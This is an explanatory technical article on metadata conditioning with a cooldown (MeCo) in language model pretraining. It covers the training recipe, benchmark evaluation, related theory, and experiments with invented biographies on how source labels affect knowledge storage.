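# Metadata conditioning with a cooldown in language model pretraining

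## How training with labels and a cooldown works

Metadata conditioning means pretraining a language model on documents that each start with a short label, usually the name of the website that published the document. The cooldown is the last part of training, which leaves out the labels so that the finished model also works on text without them. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) combined the two in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, and named the recipe MeCo, short for Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025.

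### Learning from web text

Pretraining is the long first stage of a language model's training, before developers tune it to follow instructions. The material is mostly web text. Common Crawl, an open repository of crawled pages, supplies it in bulk, and researchers filter it and strip out duplicates to build datasets such as C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM. A tokenizer then cuts each document into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network with parameters $\theta$, and at every position in a document it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. For a document $x$ of $n$ tokens, the training loss is

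$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{plain}}(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss; a token to which it gave one in a hundred adds 4.6. Each training step changes the parameters a little so as to lower this sum on a fresh batch of documents. Whatever the model picks up about grammar, facts or tone, it picks up because doing so lowers the sum.

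The formula has no place for where a document came from. Gao and colleagues illustrate the problem with web pages about Tim Cook of Apple, which range from a meme ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") to biographies that give his job. A human reader knows which is which from the site. Ordinary pretraining treats both as equivalent samples of text. Suppose every document has some source $c$. The best prediction without knowledge of the source is then an average over all the sources it might be:

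$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x_{<i})\; p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

The weights $p(c \mid x_{<i})$ are the probabilities of each latent source, the kind of source the text comes from, given the text so far. After the single word "Tim", there is little evidence about the source, so the prediction is a blend of what a joke site, an encyclopedia and a financial page would print next. After a few paragraphs, the source is usually clear from the wording. With a label, the source is known before the first token, and the sum reduces to one term.

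The same blending affects facts that change over time. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) call this averaging in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*. News text places the basketball player LeBron James at the Cavaliers in some years and at the Lakers in others, and a model trained without dates can end up with low confidence in either answer. Gao and colleagues add that mixing humor and factual writing in training may make it harder, when people use the model, to bring out the one a task calls for.

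Training only with labels could weaken a model's predictions on prompts without them. Those predictions depend on the weights in the averaging formula, and a model that always receives the source gets little training in estimating them. The cooldown is meant to fix this by training the model on unlabeled text.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) defines metadata as high-level information about a document's source, style or human preference that the document does not directly show. Researchers apply the term more loosely. For example, in *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) use quality scores and topics that a classifier or another language model infers from the text.

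### The MeCo recipe

The label in the main MeCo experiments is the domain name, the site part of a web address. Datasets built from Common Crawl often keep the address of each page, so the label costs nothing to obtain. For the Wikipedia article on Bill Gates it is en.wikipedia.org, without the part of the address that names the article. During the first 90% of training, a document looks like this:

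```
URL: en.wikipedia.org

Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple. ...
```

During the last 10%, the cooldown, the same document would look like this:

```
Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple. ...
```

In practice, a page rarely appears both with and without its label. For the DCLM runs, Gao and colleagues drew the cooldown documents from a separate part of the dataset so that the model would not train on the same text twice.

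The label is part of the model's input, but the model gets no training in predicting it. Write $m(c)$ for the whole line "URL: en.wikipedia.org" and the blank line after it. The loss for a labelled document is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}(x, c) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid m(c), x_{<i})$$

and the sum runs over the document's own tokens only. This is loss masking. Without it the loss would contain one more term, $-\log p_\theta(m(c))$, which rewards the model for guessing the website before it has read a word. That is close to a hopeless task: the most common site in DCLM, the English Wikipedia, accounts for only 0.256% of the documents. Gao and colleagues masked the label because their preliminary experiments showed slightly worse test results when the loss included it.

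If $T$ is the total number of training steps and $t$ the current one, the whole recipe comes down to

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \begin{cases} \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} & \text{if } t \le 0.9\,T \\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{plain}} & \text{if } t > 0.9\,T \end{cases}$$

In the main experiment, a model with 1.6 billion parameters trained on 160 billion tokens in batches of about 4 million, or roughly 40,000 steps. The last 10% of training, about 4,000 steps and 16 billion tokens, used no labels. In the run with 8 billion parameters, the cooldown was 12.5% of training because of how the training software saved checkpoints.

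The cooldown continues the same training run after the labels are removed. The optimizer, the algorithm that turns the loss into parameter changes, keeps its running averages of recent gradients, and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, stays on the same schedule. It rises during the first 5% of the run's steps and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. By the formula for the curve, the learning rate is about 12% of its peak when the first unlabelled batch arrives. Training on the plain documents therefore makes fairly small corrections to a model that labelled text has largely formed.

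"Cooldown" has another meaning in this field. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) uses it for the final drop in the learning rate under a schedule that otherwise holds the rate constant, a stage that typically takes up around 20% of training. A run can have that kind of cooldown and still keep its labels to the end. In MeCo, the learning rate declines for most of the run, and "cooldown" refers only to the change in the data.

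Gao and colleagues filled each 8,192-token training sequence with several documents. They blocked the model's attention from crossing between documents, so a label can influence only the text of its own document. They also started every sequence at the beginning of a document, which avoids stretches of text cut off from their label. They did both for the unlabelled comparison models too.

Fan and colleagues wrap the label in a pair of special marker tokens, repeat it on each piece of a document too long for one sequence, and leave it out for 10% of the data. This is a form of interleaving, in which labelled and plain text are mixed throughout training. When they test the model without a label, they put an empty pair of markers before the question, whereas MeCo uses plain text. Comparisons of results across the two should allow for this difference.

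### Three ways to use the finished model

When a user prompts the trained model without a label, it shows its default behavior. Most people would use a model this way, so Gao and colleagues added the cooldown for this case.

The user can also put a real label that appeared often in training, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of the prompt. The continuation should then be more like the text that site publishes. Gao and colleagues call the use of a chosen label conditional inference.

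The label can also be an invented web address that no training document needs to have come from, such as www.factquizmaster.com, which Gao and colleagues made up for a quiz benchmark. The tokenizer breaks such a name into familiar pieces, and the model plausibly applies what it has learned about real addresses with similar pieces.

If a model trained with labels gets a better score when tested without one, that is evidence that the labelled training left something useful in its parameters. A better score on a prompt that includes a label may only mean that the label is a good hint. An ordinary model might respond to the same hint, since web text contains many addresses, so Gao and colleagues gave the same invented addresses to a conventionally trained model as a control.

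### How researchers test the models

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so researchers test it mainly with multiple-choice questions. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for such tests, gives the example of a grade-school science question about whether the Earth's core is made mostly of basalt, iron, magma or quartz. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the options as A to D, and the scorer checks which letter the model gives the highest probability. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the scorer places each option after the word "Answer:" and compares the options' probabilities. Smaller models often fail at the multiple-choice format and do much better with the cloze format. However, long answers are less probable in the cloze format because they have more tokens. OLMES chooses a correction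 for each task, such as dividing the log-probability by the number of characters. Gao and colleagues score each task in both formats and keep the better result.

Few-shot testing puts solved examples at the start of the prompt, while zero-shot testing uses none. OLMES prescribes five hand-picked examples per task, the same for every model. The choice between few-shot and zero-shot matters especially for labels, because five quiz questions with answers already indicate what sort of text the model is in, which is much of the information a label would provide. Gao and colleagues switched to zero-shot prompts to bring out the effect of different addresses.

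Their headline figure is an average over ten benchmarks, nine from OLMES and one, TruthfulQA, that they added.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Options | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 4 | 25% |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 4 | 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 4 | 25% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 5 | 20% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the right continuation | 4 | 25% |
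| OpenBookQA | Applying elementary science facts | 4 | 25% |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 2 | 50% |
| Social IQA | Social situations | 3 | 33% |
| WinoGrande | Filling a blank in a sentence | 2 | 50% |
| TruthfulQA | Resisting common falsehoods | varies | varies |

Random guessing on the nine OLMES tasks would average about 31%. The conventionally trained 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 55.7% on all ten tasks, and labels add about one point. Gao and colleagues sample 1,000 questions per task, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Single benchmarks are therefore too noisy to show a one-point gain, and the average is more reliable.

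Researchers also report perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not trained on. It is the exponential of the average loss per token:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 13 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, but not necessarily better benchmark scores. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a conventionally trained model had a perplexity of 12.9 and a MeCo model had 13.3, yet both had the same average score on the ten benchmarks. Perplexity on labelled text calls for even more caution, because the label gives the model a hint about the words that follow.

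### Earlier work with labels

Researchers were putting labels in front of training text before MeCo. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text. Each sequence began with a control code, a word such as "Wikipedia", "Reviews" or "Horror" that identified the part of the data it came from. For one collection of web pages they also put the full web address in front, and made-up addresses then steered the output. Given the address of an imaginary CNN report on a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush when the address contained the year 2007, Obama for 2014 and Trump for 2018. Dhingra and colleagues labelled text by date. They further trained existing T5 models, which fill gaps in text, on news from 2010 to 2018 with prefixes such as "year: 2014". On questions about facts that change over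 time, adding the year raised the score from 28.1 to 29.6 out of 100. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, labelled text by how desirable it was. They automatically rated each sentence, or each line of computer code, and put a tag for "good" or "bad" in front of it depending on whether the rating reached a threshold. Prompted with the "good" tag, their 124-million-parameter model produced text with an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining.

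Web addresses had already been used as labels before 2025, but in CTRL they were one kind of code among many and covered only part of the data. Gao and colleagues used them across entire web datasets and on models of 600 million to 8 billion parameters. Keskar and colleagues wanted control over what a model writes. With MeCo, Gao and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether labels make pretraining more efficient, as measured by ordinary benchmarks with no label in the prompt.

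The cooldown is needed because the model must also work without labels. CTRL is always given a code, so it didn't need a cooldown. Korbak and colleagues suspected that untagged text was unfamiliar to a model trained only on tagged sentences, so they left the tags off 1% of sentences at random, which slightly improved the model's general capabilities. Gao and colleagues put the unlabeled text in the last tenth of training, a share they kept after comparing it with longer cooldowns.

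## What theory predicts about labels seen only in training

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ a possible continuation and $c$ the source of the text. Given the prompt, the probability that the text comes from $c$ and continues with $y$ is $p(c \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, c)$. Adding this up over all sources gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, c)$$

which is the averaging formula from the previous section, now for a whole continuation. Labels in training make $p(y \mid x, c)$ easier to learn but leave the model with less practice in inferring $p(c \mid x)$. Whether that trade pays off after the labels are gone depends on how well the network learns each factor and on how much the prompt reveals.

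### From the formula to a trained network

The formula holds for any text and any division into sources, so no experiment could refute it, but a network might still fail to follow it. The main reason to expect a network to follow it is that the average training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match those of the data. For text of unknown source, those probabilities are the weighted averages given by the formula.

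Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested how close small transformers come to the best possible predictor. The training sequences used an alphabet of 64 symbols and came from an equal mixture of three families of random sources, with no labels to identify the family. The best possible predictor weights the three families by their probability given the sequence so far. After four symbols, the predictions of four-layer models were within about 0.005 bits of this optimum. But in a harder task, where each symbol stood for a hidden pair of independent parts, two-layer models did slightly worse than a predictor that ignores the hidden structure. Models needed eight layers and more training to come close to the optimum.

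How fast a model can infer the source depends on the text. For two sources $a$ and $b$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)} \prod_i \frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, a)}{p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, b)}$$

so every token multiplies the odds by some factor. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this to explain why solved examples in a prompt help. They assumed that each training document follows one hidden "concept", and proved that the wrong concepts lose their weight as examples accumulate. The proof needs each example to carry more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural joins between examples take away.

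If all sources would complete a sentence in the same way, the weights drop out of the formula and a label adds nothing. *MAPLE* (2026), which tests labels on questions whose answers depend on the region, similarly concludes that a label helps only if there are competing valid answers and the label distinguishes between them.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a training set has only two sources. Reference sites supply 30% of the documents and complete a certain claim correctly 90% of the time. Fiction sites supply the other 70% and complete it correctly 20% of the time.

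If the prompt contains no clue about the source, the weights are simply the shares of the documents, and the best prediction for the true completion is

$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$$

Now take a longer prompt whose wording is 21 times as probable on a reference site as on a fiction site. The odds of a reference source rise from 3:7 to 9:1, and the prediction becomes

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.83$$

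With a reference label, the prediction is 0.90, so the longer prompt alone has most of the effect that the label would have. If each token favors the reference source by a factor of 1.1, a prompt of only 32 tokens favors it by 21 to 1.

The same numbers give the label's effect on loss. After the uninformative prompt, an ideal predictor has an average loss of 0.68 on this completion without a label and 0.45 with one. After the longer prompt, the losses are 0.46 and 0.34, so the label's advantage roughly halves. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model trained with labels, justifies them partly on the ground that they reduce uncertainty about the coming text and make prediction easier. For an ideal predictor, this is always true on average while the label is present. It would be true even if training with labels had no lasting benefit once they were removed.

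Predictions without a label depend on the errors that each kind of training leaves. Suppose a model trained without labels weights the sources correctly but has blurred them together, giving reference sites 0.76 instead of 0.90 and fiction sites 0.26 instead of 0.20. Suppose a model trained with labels has learned 0.90 and 0.20 exactly but is poor at guessing the source. It gives the reference source a weight of 0.50 on the short prompt, where 0.30 is correct, and 0.88 on the long one, where 0.90 is correct.

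| Probability of the true completion | Uninformative prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Trained without labels | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Trained with labels | 0.55 | 0.82 |

The first model's errors cancel on the short prompt, so the blurring shows only on the longer one. The second model's errors show on the short prompt but not on the longer one.

When a model misjudges the source, its loss can get worse while its benchmark score improves. Here, 0.55 is a worse prediction of the training data than 0.41, so it raises the loss, but it is better on a quiz scored on true answers. If the model had instead overestimated the chance that the source was fiction, its quiz score would have fallen.

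### What labelled documents train

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, split the prediction into finer steps. They wrote it for text that artificial grammars generate. Here $G$ is the grammar behind a text, and the label $j$ reveals some of the choices that define $G$. Without labels, there are two steps:

- (A) infer the grammar from the prompt, $p(G \mid x)$;
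- (B) continue the text by that grammar, $p(y \mid x, G)$.

With labels, the first step divides:

- (A-1) infer the label from the prompt, $p(j \mid x)$;
- (A-2) infer the grammar from the prompt and the label, $p(G \mid x, j)$;
- (B) continue the text by that grammar, as before.

Put together, the second version is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} p(j \mid x) \sum_{G} p(G \mid x, j)\; p(y \mid x, G)$$

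The split allows for labels that give only partial information about a document. For example, the label en.wikipedia.org narrows down what a web document will be like, but the document could still be a biography or a list of rivers. The rest is easier to infer once the label has ruled out most possibilities, which is the gain at (A-2). Only unlabelled documents train step (A-1), because labelled documents already include $j$.

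A simplified calculation shows why both effects arise. Imagine a model with one set of parameters for the weights $w_c = p(c \mid x)$ and another for the continuations $q_c = p(y \mid x, c)$. On an unlabelled document the loss is $-\log \sum_c w_c q_c$, and its derivative with respect to $\log q_c$ is $-r_c$, where

$$r_c = \frac{w_c\, q_c}{\sum_{k} w_k\, q_k}$$

is the probability of source $c$ after seeing the continuation. The update is shared out among the sources in these proportions. In the worked example, let a reference page give the false completion, as happens one time in ten. After an uninformative prompt, $r$ for the reference source is 0.03/0.59, about 5%. The other 95% of the update goes to the model's picture of fiction sites, though the page had nothing to do with them. A label sends the whole update to the right source. It also fixes the weights, so their parameters get no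 update at all. A real transformer does not keep the two sets of parameters apart, and the calculation is only a sketch of the tendency.

Without loss masking, the model would also be trained to predict the label. Because the label comes before the document, this would teach the model only how common each source is, $p(c)$. For the model to practice recognizing a source from its text, the label would have to come after the text.

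For tests without a label, Higuchi and colleagues' account predicts worse results on short prompts, where the source is hard to infer, and better results on long ones, where it is easy to infer. Their grammar experiments show this pattern. On web text, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) likewise reports that web-address labels help only with longer prompts. However, Higuchi and colleagues proposed the decomposition to interpret results they already had, and it gives the direction of each effect but not the size. They also use it to explain why the average loss barely changed in their experiments, but the formula does not require a gain at (A-2) to equal a loss at (A-1).

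The predicted gain on long prompts also assumes that the network treats a source it has inferred from the text much as it treats a source named in a label. The network could instead learn to handle labelled and plain text separately, and what it learned from labelled text would then be of little use without labels. In the grammar experiments, half of the sequences were unlabelled from the start of training, which gave the network many chances to connect the two kinds of text. A MeCo model, by contrast, sees its first unlabelled document after 90% of training.

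Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, prove a more general result about the drawbacks of helpful context. They define the minimum information about a task that a model's parameters must hold to reach a given error rate. More context may well lower this minimum but can never raise it, since the model can ignore the extra text. A model trained with helpful context can therefore store less, and may do badly when the context is missing. The theorem shows only that this is possible. It concerns long contexts, which may contain the facts themselves, whereas a domain name contains almost none of its site's content. Labels therefore mainly allow a model to leave out the skill of recognizing the site.

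### Learning from context that later disappears

Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025), in *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs*, prove the strongest result in favor of context present only in training. In what they call context-enhanced learning, the trainer puts helpful text before each example, computes no loss on that text, and may change or remove it as training goes on. MeCo fits this definition, with the domain name as the helpful text.

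They analyze a translation task with $d$ steps and $d+1$ alphabets of $n$ characters each. Each step shifts the string by one place and then replaces every pair of characters with a pair from the next alphabet, following a fixed phrasebook for that step. The learner sees only the first and last strings. Every character of the output depends on $2d$ characters of the input. Two randomly chosen sets of phrasebooks almost always produce uncorrelated outputs, so a learner with the wrong set gets almost no information about the right one.

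Learning the task from input-output pairs alone takes at least $n^{\Omega(d)}$ samples, where $\Omega(d)$ means that the exponent grows at least in proportion to $d$. This bound applies to methods that learn from averages over data, including the gradient descent used to train language models. If the context contains the phrasebooks and the trainer removes their rules one at a time, $O(n^6 d \log d)$ samples are enough. For a fixed alphabet size $n$, the first bound grows exponentially in the number of steps $d$, while the second grows only slightly faster than $d$. For a fixed number of steps, both are powers of $n$, and the bounds don't necessarily show that phrasebooks reduce the number of samples needed for short chains. When Zhu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a five-step task, it needed about a tenth as many examples with the phrasebooks as without them.

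The second bound depends on strong assumptions. It applies to a simplified stand-in for a transformer, in which each layer adds a table of rules from the context to a table of rules it has learned. The stand-in can use phrasebooks perfectly before learning begins, and it learns by trying candidates for each missing rule until the loss drops. For gradient descent, Zhu and colleagues have a proof only for two-step chains. They leave longer chains as a conjecture, which their simulations of ten-step chains support.

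The saving comes from a more accurate gradient. When all the other rules are in the context, an error can only come from the missing rule, so the gradient points to the right entry for that rule. When Zhu and colleagues removed more rules at once, the gradient pointed to the right entry less often. The two-source example, where 95% of an update was misdirected, shows the same problem on a small scale.

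Dropping rules from the context during training was essential, because the Llama model stored only the rules whose absence raised its training loss. Dropping a random 20% of the rules throughout training was enough for the model to reach perfect accuracy with no rules in the context. The fastest schedule raised the share of dropped rules from zero to 100% over the first 60% of training and kept it there, much like a gradual version of MeCo's cooldown.

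Unlike a phrasebook, which contains what the model has to learn, a web label such as "en.wikipedia.org" only identifies the text's source. The Llama model had also already learned to use phrasebooks on other random translation tasks, and the method failed without that preparation. A MeCo model starts from random parameters and has to learn what its labels mean during the same training run. Zhu and colleagues show that context absent from the final test can greatly affect learning, but their bounds don't estimate the size of the effect for domain names.

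### One model for many sources

The theory of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Conditional Generative Modeling on Multiple Data Sources*, is closer to web labels in one respect, because its labels do no more than name the source. There are $K$ sources and $n$ labelled samples in total. Some parameters belong to a single source and others are common to all. Wang and colleagues measure error by total variation distance, which is half the summed difference between the estimated and the true probabilities, averaged over sources. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is at most

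$$3\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\log \mathcal{N} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)}$$

where $\mathcal{N}$, the bracketing number, measures how rich the family of possible models is. It is the number of functions needed to cover every model in the family closely from above. A model that shares parameters across sources belongs to a smaller family than $K$ unconnected models do, so its bound is at least as good. In the cases that Wang and colleagues work out, the ratio of the two bounds is

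$$\sqrt{1 - \frac{K-1}{K}\,\beta}$$

where $\beta$ runs from 0, for sources with nothing in common, to 1, for identical ones. With ten sources and $\beta = 0.5$, the bound for the shared model is 74% of the bound for separate models. With $\beta = 0.9$ it is 44%. In their version of a language model, only a short vector belongs to each source and the rest of the network is common to all, so $\beta$ is close to 1.

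These are ratios of upper limits on the error, so the ratios of the actual errors may differ. Wang and colleagues also tested the prediction on image generators, using ten similar classes with 1,000 pictures each. One labelled model had an average Fréchet Inception Distance (a measure of image quality where lower is better) of 26.70, compared with 29.60 for separate models.

Wang and colleagues compare the labelled model only with separate models for each source. That comparison is of limited use for metadata conditioning, where the alternative is one unlabelled model trained on everything, since nobody would train a separate language model for each website. They also evaluate the labelled model with the label supplied, so their result does not depend on $p(c \mid x)$. The result does support half of the argument, which is that a model can learn $p(y \mid x, c)$ for many sources at once and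 learn each one better because it also learns the others.

*Why Are Conditional Generative Models Better Than Unconditional Ones?* (2022) does compare labelled with unlabelled models, again for images. It gives a sufficient condition for the labelled model to do better, which is that adjusting the label's small vector fits one class more easily than it fits the whole mixture. This condition is plausible for a website with a house style and less plausible for one that hosts anything its users upload. Here too, the labelled model has its label when it generates.

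### Two hypotheses about the gain

None of these theories explains why MeCo raises scores on prompts without labels by about a point. Gao and colleagues propose two hypotheses and call both preliminary. One is that the model learns to favor documents from useful sources, which in effect improves its mixture of training data. The other is that labels help the model form a better-organized representation of the corpus, even if it has no information about which groups of documents are good.

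The first hypothesis requires a link between lowering the loss and usefulness, because the loss weights a token from a spam page the same as one from an encyclopedia. One possible link is that parameters lower the loss more when used for sources rich in regular, repeated facts, which labels would make easier to pick out. The second hypothesis doesn't require this link, because it follows directly from sending updates to the right source.

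Gao and colleagues do not spell out tests, but the two ideas lead to different expectations.

| Experiment | If the model favors useful sources | If the model organizes the corpus better |
|---|---|---|
| Label sources that are equally good but differ in style | Little gain | Gain |
| Train without labels on more text from good sources | Much of the gain appears | Little of the gain appears |
| Use quality scores as labels | Large gain, since the score identifies the good text | No more gain than from other groupings of equal fineness |
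| Probe for the source while the model reads plain text | No clear prediction | Sources easier to tell apart |

The evidence so far does not settle which hypothesis is right, and both effects could be present. Gao and colleagues found that random strings worked as well as addresses, which fits both hypotheses, because a model could learn that a group of documents is useful without understanding its name. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, full addresses brought a speedup but quality scores did not, which counts somewhat against the first hypothesis. The grammar experiments are some evidence against the second, because labels made the source harder to read from the model's activations when the prompt was short. Gao and colleagues say they have no mechanistic understanding of the improvement.

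### Where web text breaks the assumptions

The theories assume that each source has its own stable way of writing. Domain names identify such sources only roughly. A large blogging platform has one domain but thousands of authors, and two newspapers with different domains may print the same agency report.

Sources are also very unequal in size. In DCLM, the web dataset used in the main MeCo experiments, the most common 0.2% of addresses cover 41.6% of the data, and the most common 2% cover 65.1%. The rest of the data comes from addresses with roughly a hundred documents or fewer each. A model can hardly learn a separate $p(y \mid x, c)$ for a site with five pages, so any benefit from that site's label has to come from what the site shares with others. Still, rare labels do seem to contribute, since Gao and colleagues got a smaller improvement when they replaced all but the most common addresses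 with "unknown".

Wang and colleagues further assume independent samples, a model family that contains the true distribution, and a training procedure that finds the best fit. Xie and colleagues assume that the model has fitted the training distribution exactly. A language model trained on a fixed number of tokens meets none of these assumptions. If it did, labels could not improve it, because it would already infer sources and continue their text as well as possible. The argument for labels is that they help a model learn faster from limited data, but the formula for an ideal predictor does not include learning speed.

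The weights $p(c \mid x)$ have a clear meaning when $x$ comes from one of the training sources, but a benchmark prompt with five solved quiz questions may resemble no website in the corpus. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) makes this point about the theorem of Xie and colleagues, which does not extend to arbitrary prompts in natural language. Feder and Urbanke tested a mismatch by scrambling the symbols of one of their transformer's training sources, so that the sequence came from no source in its training. After 1,024 symbols, the model's loss was still about 2.3 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor given the true source. The ideal predictor for the training sources had almost exactly the same excess loss. More text did not help, because neither the model nor this ideal predictor could give any weight to a source outside the training family.

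## Experiments on artificial languages and invented facts

Researchers cannot check a model's guesses about the source of a web document, because a web address is only a rough guide to the kind of source behind the page. With artificial data, the experimenter creates the sources and so knows where every text came from. The experimenter can also change how often a source appears, or how much its label reveals, while keeping everything else the same.

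Invented facts have a similar advantage. *The Future of Facts* (2026) points out that it is hard to estimate how often a real fact occurs in a modern training corpus, even with full access to the data. Its experiments instead use made-up entities, such as a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari and its cure. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives further reasons to use invented biographies. No fact about a person follows from the others, so a correct answer must come from memory rather than reasoning. Earlier work also suggests that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts much as large models do.

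### Measuring knowledge in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a model can store and how much less it stores when most of the training text is junk. The facts describe invented people, each with a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The employer determines the city of work. A program turns each person's facts into a paragraph by picking one of 50 sentence templates for each attribute and shuffling the sentences. Each person appears repeatedly in different wording, and each appearance counts as one exposure.

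Because the values are random, we can calculate how much information a biography contains. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, which makes about $2.1 \times 10^{14}$ combinations, or 47.6 bits. With 100,000 people and 160 million possible names, each name adds $\log_2 1600 = 10.6$ bits. A dataset of 100,000 people thus contains about 5.8 million bits.

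A trained model usually knows only part of this. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate the least information that a model must contain to predict the facts as well as it does, and divide by its number of parameters $P$. For $N$ people the result is

$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left[\left(\log_2 N_0 - \frac{p_1}{\ln 2}\right) + \left(\log_2 S_0 - \frac{p_2}{\ln 2}\right)\right]$$

where $N_0$ is the number of possible names and $S_0$ the number of possible combinations of values. The model's average loss on a full name is $p_1$, and its average loss on all of one person's values together is $p_2$. Dividing a loss by $\ln 2$ converts it to bits. If the model guesses the values blindly, $p_2$ equals $\ln S_0$ and the second bracket is zero. If it knows them all, $p_2$ is zero and each person counts for the full 47.6 bits. Partial knowledge earns partial credit: a model that knows everyone's birth year and no other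 value gets $\log_2 200 = 7.6$ bits per person for it. The formula ignores the loss on filler words, which contain no facts.

Allen-Zhu and Li mostly trained models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 1 million to 500 million parameters. After 1,000 exposures to each person, the models reached 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. After 100 exposures, they reached about 1 bit. After further training on questions about half of the people, the models could use most of the facts they had stored about the other half to answer the same questions.

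Later estimates of capacity are higher. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter for random sequences of tokens, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the range in the literature as 2 to 4. The exact value matters little for the junk experiment because it compares models using the same measure.

### Useful biographies among junk

In the junk experiment, one eighth of the training tokens came from biographies of the $N$ people the model was supposed to learn about, and the rest came from biographies of 100 million other invented people. When $N$ was 50,000, each of these other people appeared less than once on average in the whole run, so the model could learn almost nothing about any of them.

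Allen-Zhu and Li then put one special token in front of every useful biography, to stand in for a domain name such as wikipedia.org. They did not tell the model in advance what the token meant. The table gives the capacity for useful facts as a fraction of the capacity after 100 exposures without junk, which was about 1 bit per parameter.

| Other seven eighths of the text | Token on useful text | Exposures | Capacity for useful facts |
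|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million junk people | No | 100 | 1/20 |
| 100 million junk people | No | 300 | 1/3 |
| 100 million junk people | No | 600 | 1/1.5 |
| 100 million junk people | No | 1,000 | 1/1.3 |
| 1,000 people, endlessly repeated | No | 100 | Unchanged |
| 100 million junk people | Yes | 100 | 1/2 |
| 100 million junk people | Yes | 300 | Unchanged |

On these figures, a model with 5.8 million parameters can store facts about roughly 100,000 people after 100 exposures without junk data. With junk data, it can store the equivalent of about 5,000, and adding the token raises that to 50,000, a tenfold gain. At 300 exposures, the gain is threefold. Uneven tuning is unlikely to explain these gains, because Allen-Zhu and Li deliberately put more effort into tuning the junk runs that had no token.

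The fixed baseline understates how much capacity the longer runs lose to junk. After 1,000 exposures without junk, a model stores 2 bits per parameter, compared with 1 in the baseline. Measured against those 2 bits, junk still cuts capacity by a factor of about 2.6 at 1,000 exposures. With the token, a model trained with junk matches the baseline's capacity at 300 exposures, but it processes 24 times as much text.

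The run with 1,000 repeated people shows that dilution alone does no harm. Their biographies contain only about 65,000 bits, so a model can memorize them, after which they produce little loss and barely change its parameters. Random junk keeps introducing new people, whose birth cities the model cannot predict however long it trains. Training on each one adjusts the parameters to fit a fact that will probably never come up again.

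The token plausibly works by keeping training on junk from interfering with the useful facts. Junk and useful biographies use the same sentence templates, so without a token the model can tell them apart only by recognizing the name. With a token, it can learn to treat unmarked people as unpredictable and to recall facts only about marked ones. Allen-Zhu and Li note that marking the junk instead also works, which suggests that the token helps by letting the model distinguish the two groups.

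They conclude that language models can detect which domains are rich in high-quality knowledge and prioritize them. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the model prioritized text with repeated, learnable facts. The useful biographies recurred more often than the junk but were no truer or better written. With 200,000 useful people, each one appears about 71 times as often as each junk person. On the web, such repeated text may come from an encyclopedia or from a site that prints the same false claim on every page.

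The experiment also omits the cooldown, which is half of the MeCo recipe, and Allen-Zhu and Li do not compare recall with and without the token. The result shows that a label can help a model store facts, but not that the model can still recall them without the label.

### Invented people in real web text

A label is close to its most useful when the junk looks exactly like the useful text. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, instead mixed similar biographies with real web pages. They found a threshold, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li had found a gradual recovery.

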